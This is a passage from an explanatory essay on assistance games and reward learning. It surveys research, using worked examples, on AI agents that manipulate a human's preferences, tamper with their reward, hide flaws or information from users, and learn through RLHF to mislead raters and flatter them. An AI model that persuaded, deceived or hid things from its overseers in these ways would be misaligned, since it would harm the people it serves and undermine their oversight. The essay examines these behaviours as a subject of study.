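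The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63%, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. If the clerk has three gestures and twelve kinds of request, the assistant needs three responses that together satisfy as many requests as possible. Finding the best set of responses becomes very hard as the numbers of gestures and requests grow.

In this method, the human rarely changes how she signals, while the assistant adapts quickly. The guarantee holds only if a person follows the human's part.

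The guarantee also requires that the sequence of preferences not depend on what the players do. If an opponent could choose each preference after watching them play, no algorithm would keep the shortfall small. With three preferences and two signals, a fixed pair of rules can succeed in at least two thirds of the rounds, but the opponent can keep the players from succeeding in more than half. They would fall short of the fixed pair by at least a sixth of the rounds, however long they played.

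We can't infer much about a clerk's behavior from this worst case, because she isn't trying to make her assistant fail. But her wishes may change because of what the assistant does, and the guarantee doesn't cover that. It doesn't cover coaching either, because the reward in each round depends only on that round's preference and actions, and the model includes no skill that could improve.

### Teaching or just acting

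The paperclip lesson works only if the robot interprets it correctly. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass, which sees a person take the pavement. Suppose the two routes are equally good and the robot initially assigns equal probability to grass being allowed or forbidden.

A *literal* person goes where she wants, and if grass is allowed she takes the pavement half the time. If the robot sees her take the pavement, it should conclude that there is still a one in three chance that grass is allowed. A *pedagogic* person chooses her route to teach the robot, so if grass were allowed, she would walk on it to show that. If she takes the pavement, the robot should conclude that grass is forbidden.

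The robot may not know which kind of person it is watching. Milli and Dragan prove that one mistake is safer than the other. Call the literal and pedagogic human H₀ and H₁, the robots that expect them R₀ and R₁, and the shared payoff U. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁. The second holds because H₁'s teaching is designed to improve results with R₀, so she does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀. A robot that mistakes a teacher for someone who is just doing the task therefore never does worse than one that mistakes someone who is just doing the task for a teacher.

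Milli and Dragan checked this with data from 60 people who had moved through grids with three colours of tile, where each colour was either safe or lost them points. Half earned points only for themselves. The others knew that another person would learn from their route and that they would get a bonus for that person's points. Milli and Dragan then had robots infer from the routes which colours were safe.

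The robot that expected teaching did worse than the literal robot with people who weren't trying to teach, as the proof predicts. Surprisingly, it also did slightly worse with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant.

Part of the reason seems to be that people vary. The teaching model fit only 70% of the people asked to teach better than the literal model did, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the others. But in simulations of this mixture, the robot that expected teaching still did better than the literal one, so people must also differ from the model in other ways. The participants were also teaching another person, and they might have taught a robot differently.

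Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) argue the opposite in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*: a robot that expects teaching gives people more control over the result, whether or not its model of them is accurate. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each adds one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

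Suppose the human wants A, but the robot starts with a 20% belief in A. She puts her block at the side. A literal robot calculates that someone who wants B would do the same half the time, so its belief in A rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. B still seems more likely, so the robot puts its block on top. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have put its own at the side, so they build B whatever she does. This happens whenever the robot's starting belief in A is below one third.

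By contrast, a robot that expects the human to teach it reasons that someone who wants B should put her block on top, because that clearly signals B. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean A and adds another one there. The human can now get either shape, and she loses nothing by signalling which one she wants.

Both arguments hold in this example. If people want A 20% of the time, the average scores are:

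| | Robot expects her to just act | Robot expects her to teach |
|---|---|---|
| She just acts | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| She teaches | 1.6 | 2.0 |

These scores match Milli and Dragan's ranking, and a robot that meets each person only once may do better by taking her literally. But the literal robot never builds A, however well the person knows it. With the other robot, someone who gets the wrong shape can learn the signal and get the right shape next time. For an assistant that works with the same clerk every day, that control is probably worth a few early mistakes.

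Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning gives the best possible result in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't lower the score. The proof doesn't cover the paperclip game, where signalling lowers the score by 0.02 points. It also assumes that players never choose a worse action by mistake. The researchers tested the method only by calculation, without human participants.

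### When the human is still learning

So far, the human has known what she wants, but the clerk may not know how much she minds sorting until she has done it for a few weeks without complaints. If the AI asks her before then, her answer might be wrong. In the earlier calculation, asking is worth a point only if her answer has more than about a 64% chance of being right.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this problem in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019). A multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is a standard model of learning by trial. The player learns about several options with unknown average rewards by trying them. In the assistive version, the human asks for an option, but the robot decides which one she gets. She then sees the reward. The robot sees only her request and its own choice.

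If a person already knows her preferences and only occasionally asks for something by mistake, the robot can choose whatever she has asked for most often. This fails if she is still learning what she likes. Suppose a robot sets up her desk each morning. The usual arrangement is worth 5 points to her. A new one is worth 7 on average, but only 2 on the first day she tries it. She goes back to asking for the usual one, and the robot concludes that she prefers it. If she later asks for the new one again, the robot treats the request as a mistake and sets up the usual one. She never gets a second day with the new arrangement and loses 2 points a day on average.

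Chan and colleagues prove that a pair can get stuck like this. They also prove that a robot can avoid it by making sure the human keeps trying every option, but less and less often. This works if she most often asks for the option with the best average so far.

In one experiment, robots learned to help simulated humans choose among four options over 50 rounds. The table shows how much the robots' help changed the total reward.

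| How the simulated human learns | Robot has the right model of her | Robot assumes she knows what she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best so far, sometimes a random option | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a reward, switches after none | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks options by their chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours promising options it knows less about | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

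Assuming that she already knew made the results worse in four of the five cases. The largest gain came with a human who learns badly when alone, so a poor learner can still be easy to help. This human repeats an option if it was just rewarded and switches if it wasn't, so the robot can infer the last reward from each request.

In a retrospective, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan says the paper's main contribution is the result about getting stuck. He worries that the setting may be too simple to be interesting, and thinks a test with real human data would have made the paper much stronger. He also notes that it isn't obvious how to build a model of human learning into a practical algorithm.

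In one variant, the robot could either choose an option itself or let the human choose. It learned to try all the options first so that she could find out what she liked. It then watched her choices to learn her preferences too, and finally it chose for her.

In the model, the options have fixed values, so the robot can affect what the human knows about her preferences but not the preferences themselves. A real person's tastes may depend partly on what the robot gives her to try.

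## When the agent can change its teacher

An agent that learns its goal from a person can sometimes score more by changing what that person wants. Suppose the clerk loses 3 points for each batch she works on. The office earns 120 points if the assistant learns to sort and 102 if it coaches her, so the assistant should learn. If the assistant can persuade her that sorting is no effort, and the score uses her new preference, coaching earns 162 points, even though it is still worth only 102 by her old preference.

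### The argument step by step

The argument needs five premises:

1. The agent's score depends on what the human wants, or on what she says she wants.
2. The agent's actions can change this.
3. Some wishes are easier to satisfy than others.
4. The score judges the result by the wishes she has after the change.
5. Changing her loses fewer points than it gains.

If all five are true, the agent does better by changing her than by giving her what she originally wanted.

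In the office, the best possible score is 120 with the old preference and 162 with the new one. Each batch spent persuading her lowers the score by 9 points, so the assistant could spend four batches on persuasion and still score 126. Persuasion would even help an assistant that learns to sort. Its score would rise from 120 to 135 because her effort during the lessons would no longer count.

A designer can most easily attack the fourth premise. If the score keeps using the clerk's original preference, persuading her gains nothing.

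### Bias in assistance games

An assistance game seems to do this, because the human's preference θ stays the same. Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that the problem remains. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) The robot has to infer θ using a model of how people act on their preferences, and he considers these models far too simple.

If a robot assumes that people are perfectly rational, and it can predict and control what the human says, it can make her confirm whichever goal is easiest to achieve. Armstrong argues that giving the robot several models of human error doesn't help, because the robot can also influence which model seems to fit. In his most extreme case, someone with a gun forces a person to say she is perfectly happy. A robot that assumes she is perfectly rational would conclude that she likes being threatened, while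 one with a sensible model would conclude that she is lying.

*Biased reward-learning in CIRL* gives a formal version. The game starts in a state where no action earns anything or affects the next state. By the rules of the game, the robot's first action therefore makes no difference. But one of its possible actions manipulates the human, for example with a trick, propaganda or a drug. If the robot takes that action, she behaves from then on as if she wanted θ₂. Otherwise she pursues θ₁. Her policy is

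I·π(θ₂) + (1 − I)·π(θ₁),

where π(θ) is the best policy for someone who wants θ, and I is 1 if the robot manipulated her and 0 if it didn't.

The robot can predict all of this and still be unable to infer what she wants. The correct explanation is that she wants θ₁ and the manipulation makes her act against her own interests, but other explanations fit her behaviour equally well. There would be no problem if a designer could list every manipulative action in advance.

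Or perhaps she has always had a compound wish, for θ₂ if the robot takes that action and θ₁ if it doesn't. The clerk would then want to sort if someone persuades her and to avoid sorting otherwise. The standard game excludes such wishes because its rewards depend only on the current state and actions. If the designer lets rewards depend on the whole history, the robot can treat the compound wish as a fixed fact about her. The robot is then formally only learning what she wants, but it still compares 120 with 162 and persuades her.

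Even that comparison depends on an arbitrary scale. Halving every number in a preference doesn't change the behaviour it recommends, so the clerk's behaviour can't show whether coaching her after persuasion is worth 162 points or 81. Yet the robot would persuade her in the first case and not in the second. The designer could choose the scales so that neither half of the wish is more attractive, but would first have to decide which wishes are compound. That is difficult because we can describe either kind of wish as a mixture of the other, as with *grue*, a word philosophers invented that means green before some date and blue after it.

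### Would anyone build such a robot?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commented on Armstrong's post that an implementation with this problem would look "kind of silly". Designers usually assume that a person's values are fixed before the robot's first action, and that what the person says is evidence about those values. Under these assumptions, the robot can't expect its own actions to push its beliefs about the values in a particular direction.

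Another commenter, jessicata, gave an example. A robot thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. It also assumes that she will answer truthfully 80% of the time, whether or not it gives her the drug. It expects her to say yes with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 44%. A yes would raise its belief to 73% and a no would lower it to 14%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each answer is, is 40%, the same as the robot's initial belief.

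So the robot calculates that giving her heroin wouldn't help it get a yes. If heroin is worth 5 points to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't, giving it to her loses a point on average, so the robot won't do it.

The reply is correct about incentives, because a robot that is trying to discover fixed values and has one model of the person has no reason to aim for a particular answer. But the robot may still reach the wrong answer. Someone who had actually received heroin would probably ask for more, and the robot would then mistakenly raise its belief to 73%.

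Armstrong answered that a robot might use one model to predict what people do and another to interpret it. The first would predict that she asks for more heroin, and the second would treat her request as proof that she likes it. Both commenters thought this was a strange design that nobody had proposed. That is a fair defence of the published theory, but a system trained by trial and error can come close to this design without anyone intending it. Training reinforces behaviour based on the person's real reactions, which take the place of an accurate predictive model, and a fixed rule interprets those reactions by converting them into reward.

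A commenter on *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* raised a different objection, that the game can't represent manipulation. The robot sees the whole state of the world but not θ, so the human's mind isn't part of that state. The game would need a hidden mental state and a rule for how the robot's actions affect it. This is true of the standard game, but the assistant can still persuade the clerk to change her mind, even though the theory doesn't cover that case. The commenter thought this a minor failing, since an AI can hardly work out what somebody wants if she doesn't know herself. In the invoice example, though, the clerk knew what she wanted until the assistant talked her out of it.

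### The house with hidden flaws

A robot can also go wrong without trying to change anyone's mind. In an example from a research forum, a robot builds a house, which a person then either approves or has torn down. The robot can build a house without flaws 80% of the time, and it can always hide flaws. A house it builds openly earns 10 points if she approves it and nothing if she rejects it. If she approves a house with hidden flaws, it is worth −100 to her if she objects to the hiding and 11 if she likes it. The robot doesn't know which is true.

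The robot assumes that she plays the game perfectly, so it expects her to reject a house with hidden flaws if she objects to their being hidden. But she can't see the flaws, so she approves the house. The robot concludes that she likes having flaws hidden from her and goes on hiding them.

Suppose the robot starts with a probability p that she likes having flaws hidden. Building openly earns 8 points per house on average, if she rejects the flawed houses. For a single house, hiding flaws is better only if 11p is greater than 8, so p must be above 73%. But a robot that will build 20 houses can hide flaws in the first one to test her reaction. If she rejects that house, the robot has lost 8 points and builds openly from then on. If she approves it, the robot expects 3 extra points per house. The test is worthwhile if p is above 8/(3 × 20 + 8), or about 12%. If she approves the first house but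 actually objects to hidden flaws, she ends up with −2,000 points instead of 160.

Christiano's reply doesn't cover this case, because the robot has only one model and treats her values as fixed. The robot goes wrong because it is certain that she would notice hidden flaws. A robot that allowed for her missing them would be far more careful. At p = 75% and with one house to build, building openly is the better choice if the chance that she would miss them is more than 1%.

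The same discussion includes the opposite mistake. A person wants to solve a puzzle but needs a hint. The robot assumes that she could solve it if she wanted to, so when she gives up, it concludes that she doesn't care and never offers the hint. An assistant with a record of complaints might similarly conclude that the clerk doesn't mind making mistakes, and so fail to coach her even when she would have welcomed it.

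### Learning that the agent can't influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines exactly what would prevent such bias. It describes a learning process as a rule that gives each possible reward function R a probability, P(R | h), after a complete history h of actions and observations. The agent tries to score well on whichever reward function it ends up with.

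The process is *unriggable* if the agent can't push the reward in any direction on average. This means that, from any point in the history, the expected value of

Σ P(R | h)·R

is the same whatever policy the agent follows.

It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward depends only on facts about the environment, and learning consists of discovering those facts. Write μ for a possible environment. There must then be some fixed P(R | μ) such that

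P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ)·P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over all environments. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't always true.

In the paper's example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and treats the first answer as final. Becoming a banker is worth 10 points and becoming a doctor is worth 1. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The child can't expect a better answer from one parent than from the other, but the answer may still depend on which one the child asks. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the process is riggable, because the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask.

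Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid with two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. They treated the mother's answer as correct and deducted 0.1 points per move. The table compares an agent that learns from whichever parent it asks first with one whose goal is whatever the mother would say.

| What the parents would say | First agent's own expected score | Its score by the mother's answer | Second agent's score |
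|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor; agent knows | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor; agent knows | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Same answer from both; agent doesn't know which | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because only a real answer changes its reward. In the second, it avoids both parents and takes the money, because until it asks, its score is the average of the banker's reward and the doctor's. In the third, it asks the father because he is nearer.

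The invoice assistant could avoid asking a question for the same reason. Suppose it knows the clerk would say that her effort is worth 3 points a batch, but until she says so, the score uses 1.5, the average of 0 and 3. If the assistant doesn't ask, coaching scores 132. If it asks, its best option is learning, which scores 120. So it coaches without asking, which scores 102 by her real preference.

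An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards without swapping the sides. The point is still equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent earns the point when its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

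The paper proves that any unriggable process has the same average reward after every history as some uninfluenceable process with a large enough set of environments. But that equivalent process can have a goal nobody intended. In the career example, when both parents would say banker, it uses one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

A riggable process can even lead the agent to choose an action that lowers its score under every reward it might learn. Suppose asking the mother deducts 1 point under either career. A child who knows both answers still asks her, because 9 points as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor. The paper also proves that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its rewards would lead the agent to make this kind of sacrifice.

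A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened without the agent's influence. Suppose a firm tells an agent to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write its own reward. If the instruction refers instead to the reward that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. For the clerk, the firm would use the preference she would have reported if the assistant had never spoken to her. Coaching is then worth 102 and learning 120, whatever she says after the assistant tries to influence her.

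This protection requires the firm to estimate what she would have said, perhaps by asking clerks who have no assistant. The firm must also decide in advance what counts as asking and answering. It gives up most of its freedom to correct a bad definition later because, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

### Tracing the incentive

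*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams to find where an agent might gain from interfering. Each diagram has symbols for the agent's actions, facts about the world and rewards, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can gain by changing a fact only if a path of arrows leads from its action through that fact to a reward. Even then, whether the agent has an incentive to change the fact depends on the numbers in the model.

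In the office, the agent can affect its score by persuading the clerk to change their preference. Designers can break this link between persuasion and the score in different ways, which Everitt and colleagues compare in a grid world with rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds, but the program initially rewards rocks. A user corrects the program if the agent walks past them, and the agent can also reach switches that alter the reward.

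An ordinary agent switches on the reward for both rocks and diamonds and collects both. An agent that judges its plans by the current reward, and accounts for how a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that judges its plans by the current reward but assumes that reward will never change neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and it ends up collecting diamonds. The robot in an assistance game goes straight to the user and then collects diamonds.

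For that last kind of robot, Everitt and colleagues conclude that the only reason to influence what the human says is to make it more informative about what she wants. What she says affects the reward only through the robot's later choices. The conclusion depends on three assumptions: what she says affects only what the robot knows, the robot learns nothing from it about the world beyond her wishes, and the reward doesn't depend on it directly. The first assumption would fail if the clerk's manager read her answers and gave her more batches whenever she said she didn't mind sorting.

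Even with all three assumptions, the robot might press her for information in ways she would hate. The designer also has to specify how her behaviour reflects her wishes, and the usual rule is that she tries to get what she wants but sometimes makes mistakes. That rule may not describe someone the robot has tampered with, as in the house example. Basing the reward on what would have happened without the robot's influence avoids the need for this rule, but the robot may then ignore a real correction because she wouldn't have made it without that influence.

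### Manipulating someone else's teacher

Preventing an agent from changing what its own human wants doesn't protect other people. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) describes two people who each have an AI agent during a pandemic. The agents make two types of vaccine, and the two people may want them in different proportions. Each agent learns what its own human wants from what she says. One agent can poison the other agent's human so that she gives no feedback. The second agent then doesn't learn her preference, and the first can gain from the change in what the second produces.

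Ward proposes solving this by having each agent assume that all people want similar things. The first agent can then learn about its own goal from what the other person says, so it may do better by listening to her than by silencing her. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that this fix is temporary, because once the agent has learned all it can about its goal, it gains nothing more from listening and the incentive to manipulate returns.

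Ward accepts this, and suggests that agents might stay uncertain for longer if people are unsure of their own preferences or change them over time. He also admits that people may not want similar things, and that the assumption could encourage an agent to interrogate the other person. Shah's objection seems to rule out the assumption as a lasting safeguard, but the assumption might still help early on, while the agents have a lot to learn.

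Ward also proves that if a manipulator could make a person do anything, and what it makes her do is unrelated to her own preferences, an observer can learn nothing about those preferences by watching her. This holds even if the manipulator never acts, as long as the observer can't tell whether it has.

### Hiding things from the human

An agent can also affect a person's decisions by controlling what she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies assistance games in which neither player sees everything. It defines an action as interference if it gives the human less information than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

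Sometimes the best assistant gives the human more information. In one example, it installs software on a remote machine with error messages turned off, and the installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment that earns 1 point if the software is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without messages, the experiment loses half a point on average, so she doesn't run it. If the assistant turns the messages on, she runs it only when the installation has worked, and the pair earns half a point on average. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere if both players play as well as possible.

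They identify three situations in which it can pay to interfere.

**The assistant knows something it can't say.** The human wants to install one of several versions of a program. The assistant knows which versions will work with her other software but can't tell her, so it removes the incompatible ones from the list. If she knows the assistant does this, she can infer that the remaining versions are compatible. If the assistant could send her a message, it wouldn't need to remove any versions.

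An assistant can have an incentive to mislead a user in order to learn what she prefers. Suppose she is choosing between two computers that differ only in the make of their main processor, which she cares about slightly. She cares much more about whether a computer is built for graphics chips or ordinary processors, and the assistant will later have to make that choice for her. So it makes one of the two machines look like a graphics machine and watches which one she picks. This incentive disappears if she and the assistant can talk freely, or if she is willing to use her choices as a code.

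**More information would lead her to make worse decisions.** She has to pick between two command options, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7 points with equal probability. The assistant can give her a manual with the exact values or a summary that shows only which option is better. The example uses a standard formula for human error, under which she makes more mistakes when the difference is small. With the manual, she chooses correctly 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7, so she earns 3.86 points on average. With the summary, she treats the better option as worth its average value of 4 points, chooses correctly 98% of the time and earns 3.93 on average.

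Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products, each with one quality she could see and one she couldn't. The assistant could hide products from her. When it knew nothing that she didn't know, hiding products only lowered the score. The more it knew, the more it gained by hiding them. When she chose almost at random, its best strategy was to hide four of the five, effectively making the choice for her.

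In all these cases, the interference raises the human's own reward. The shortened list seems harmless if she knows how the assistant shortened it and can ask for the rest. The summary is harmless too if she can still open the manual. But an assistant that hides four products out of five has taken over her decision. The false choice between computers is the hardest to defend, since she believes she is choosing a machine that isn't there. Emmons and colleagues suggest telling users when an assistant interferes and letting them override it.

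These results limit the claim that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive. Under the assumptions of Everitt and colleagues, a robot in an assistance game has no reason to corrupt its own evidence about what the human wants, but it may still have a reason to mislead her to get better evidence. The fake graphics machine is consistent with their conclusion, because the assistant alters what she sees to make her choice more informative.

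### Which preference should count?

All the remedies that set the human's preference in advance assume there is one right preference. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead lets that preference, θ, change during the game and lets the agent's actions affect it. The same person may then want the agent to do different things at different times, and the designer has to choose which of those preferences to judge the result by.

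They compare eight ways to choose, and the table applies each to the clerk. The assumptions are that the assistant can persuade her while she works on the first batch, that her effort is not counted from the second batch on, and that her preference would otherwise stay at 3.

| Objective | Which preference judges the result | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Persuades and coaches (159) |
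| Final reward | Hers at the end | Persuades and coaches (162) |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Learns (120) |
| Natural shifts | The one she would have had without the assistant | Learns (120) |
| Constrained real-time | Hers at each moment, with any influence on it forbidden | Learns (120) |
| Myopic | Hers now, for one batch at a time | Leaves her to sort as before (40) |
| Privileged | One the designer selects | Learns if the designer selects 3, coaches if 0 |
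| Unambiguous improvement | Every preference she could have | Either learns or coaches |

Judging by the initial preference works well here, but it can lock a person into something they would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues describe a man who starts out believing in unhealthy ways of thinking, which a therapy chatbot that serves his initial preference would keep encouraging. Serving the initial preference can even push people away from it. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his first wish motivates him to become a poet and keeps him at it, however unhappy he is.

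Real-time reward has the opposite weakness. The AI loses 100 points the first time it shows Bob conspiracy theories, but after that he believes them and it gains 100 each time. Over three steps or more, the AI scores higher by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple class of games with two possible preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. In these games, if the new preference allows a higher average reward, real-time reward always favours the change when the game is long enough.

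A shorter scoring period can remove this incentive but create others. Clickbait raises a reader's interest at first but later makes her trust the recommendations less, so a program will choose it if it looks only one step ahead, but not if it plans further ahead. In the office, scoring each batch separately removes the reason to persuade the clerk, but also the reason to teach anyone, because a lesson doesn't raise the score for the current batch.

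We can't tell from the numbers which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe someone manipulated into a belief or someone whose change of mind most people would welcome. The clerk's effort could fall from 3 points to 0 because the assistant wore her down, or because she found sorting quite pleasant once batches stopped coming back. The four numbers 120, 102, 135 and 162 are the same in both cases.

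Their own proposal, the last row of the table, accepts a plan only if it scores at least as high as having no AI under every preference the person could have. It also rules out any plan that another plan beats under some preferences and matches under the rest. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only plan that passes. In the clerk's case, the office would earn 40 points without an assistant by her old preference and 100 by her new one. Learning earns 120 and 135, and coaching earns 102 and 162, so both plans pass. The firm still has to decide whether to use her old preference, under which she minds the work and learning scores higher, or her new one, under which she no longer minds it and coaching scores higher.

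## Language models trained on human approval

Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. The rater is the teacher, and her approval is the score. In the accounts office, a batch can still be returned after the clerk approves it. Ratings often have no such later check, so a model can more easily score well by misleading its teacher.

### From ratings to a reward

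The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements, often with the Bradley–Terry formula described at the start. The language model then trains on the predicted ratings.

Suppose a trainer wants a language model to answer questions correctly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out that establishing the correct answer can take several experts working without a time limit. Hiring one person to judge answers quickly costs less, and running a program that predicts her judgments costs even less, so the program supplies the reward. The program can also learn her mistakes. For example, if raters trust answers that contain statistics, the language model can earn reward by making statistics up.

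Training a language model on human approval can easily meet three of the four conditions for the failure: the trainer wants the model to acquire an ability, the score goes up, and the model may still lack the ability. The model already writes its answers without human help, so testing it alone only requires checking independently whether those answers are right.

The condition that the teacher changed is harder to meet. People usually give their ratings first, and the reward model then stays fixed, so the language model can't affect the raters during training and can only exploit weaknesses they already have. The teacher can change if the same people keep using the model and the company keeps retraining it on their feedback.

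### Does approval training teach models to mislead?

The evidence that ordinary RLHF does this is weaker than it seemed in 2024. Wen and colleagues reported that RLHF made models better at convincing people but hardly any better at the task. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, then examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result.

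In one of the tasks, the model had to answer a question about a story and argue for its answer. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text), but the training program cut them to fewer than 500. For about 88% of the questions, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to settle the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could only score how convincing the argument sounded.

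Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments, this time with the full story, a newer model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, the level of guessing between two options.

They also tried the newer model and instructions with the stories cut as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it did not fall while the reward rose, as it had originally. The missing text therefore explains much of why the model failed to learn the task, but the model or instructions also affected whether it learned to game the reward.

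Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws were part of the design, because real raters don't have time to check a long article and many training programs cut long texts. Raters' lack of time is a fair defence of using a reward model without access to the story, but it is no reason to withhold the story from the model that has to answer. When a model can't learn the task, persuasion is the main way left to raise its reward, so the experiment gives little evidence about what a model would do if it could learn.

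The replication was also limited, as it included no human evaluators and covered only one of the three experiments. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead.

### What the 2024 experiment measured

The original study is still useful because it compared correctness with the approval of real people. Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about stories and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar answers and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots. Each program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because people in a pilot study mostly checked code with a few simple tests.

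The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge answers and 10 students to judge programs. Each group saw the models' outputs for 250 problems, from before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. Evaluators had three minutes per answer or ten per program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
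|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier problems can't explain the increase. Careless evaluators don't seem to explain it either, since they used the full three minutes for answers from both models and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540).

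In another control, the researchers rewarded the models for actual correctness. Their outputs were then correct more often, and the evaluators approved far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused the problem. The control doesn't show how common flaws this serious are in real training.

The models' mistakes became harder to find. The question-answering model produced more believable false evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so people checked it with their own simple tests, which it often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

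The programming result may be the more reliable of the two, though the training program also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect, but they didn't rerun the experiment. The result also depends on only ten evaluators, and the rise in their individual error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

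The same people judged both models' outputs and made more mistakes on the trained model's. Wen and colleagues describe this as RLHF weakening people's ability to evaluate, but the people's skill hadn't changed. The trained model exploited weaknesses in their judgement. It gave some of them a false belief about a particular answer, but nobody tested whether they judged later answers any worse.

A warning system might help such evaluators, but the one the researchers tried did little better than guessing on the models from this study. It looked for signs of wrong answers in a model's internal activity. An earlier version had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

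### Agreement as a route to approval

A model can also win approval by agreeing with people, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of comparison data from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

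A small bias in human ratings can become a large bias in the model trained on them. Suppose that when two answers are equally accurate, raters choose the more agreeable one 55% of the time. With β = 1, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that answer about 0.2 points more reward. A model trained only to maximise reward would give the more agreeable answer every time. In practice, trainers usually also penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour, which weakens the effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which a bias in preference data distorts the reward and then the model's behaviour.

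It isn't settled how much of the sycophancy in today's models comes from RLHF. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one early study found sycophancy in models before any such training, while a later test of OpenAI's untuned models did not. The behaviour is common. The same paper cites a study of 11 models in which the models took whichever side of a moral conflict the user was on in 48% of cases.

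An agent that learns from corrections has to change its answer sometimes, so a test should not count every change as sycophancy. One benchmark in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts only how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, and puts changes from a wrong answer to a right one in a separate category.

This kind of sycophancy exploits a preference the raters already had. These measurements cover only the model, so they can't show whether the model also changes anyone's judgement over time.

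### When the users are the raters

A company can also train a model on feedback from its users, such as a thumbs up. The model then has information about the person who will rate it, which it usually lacks with a paid rater.

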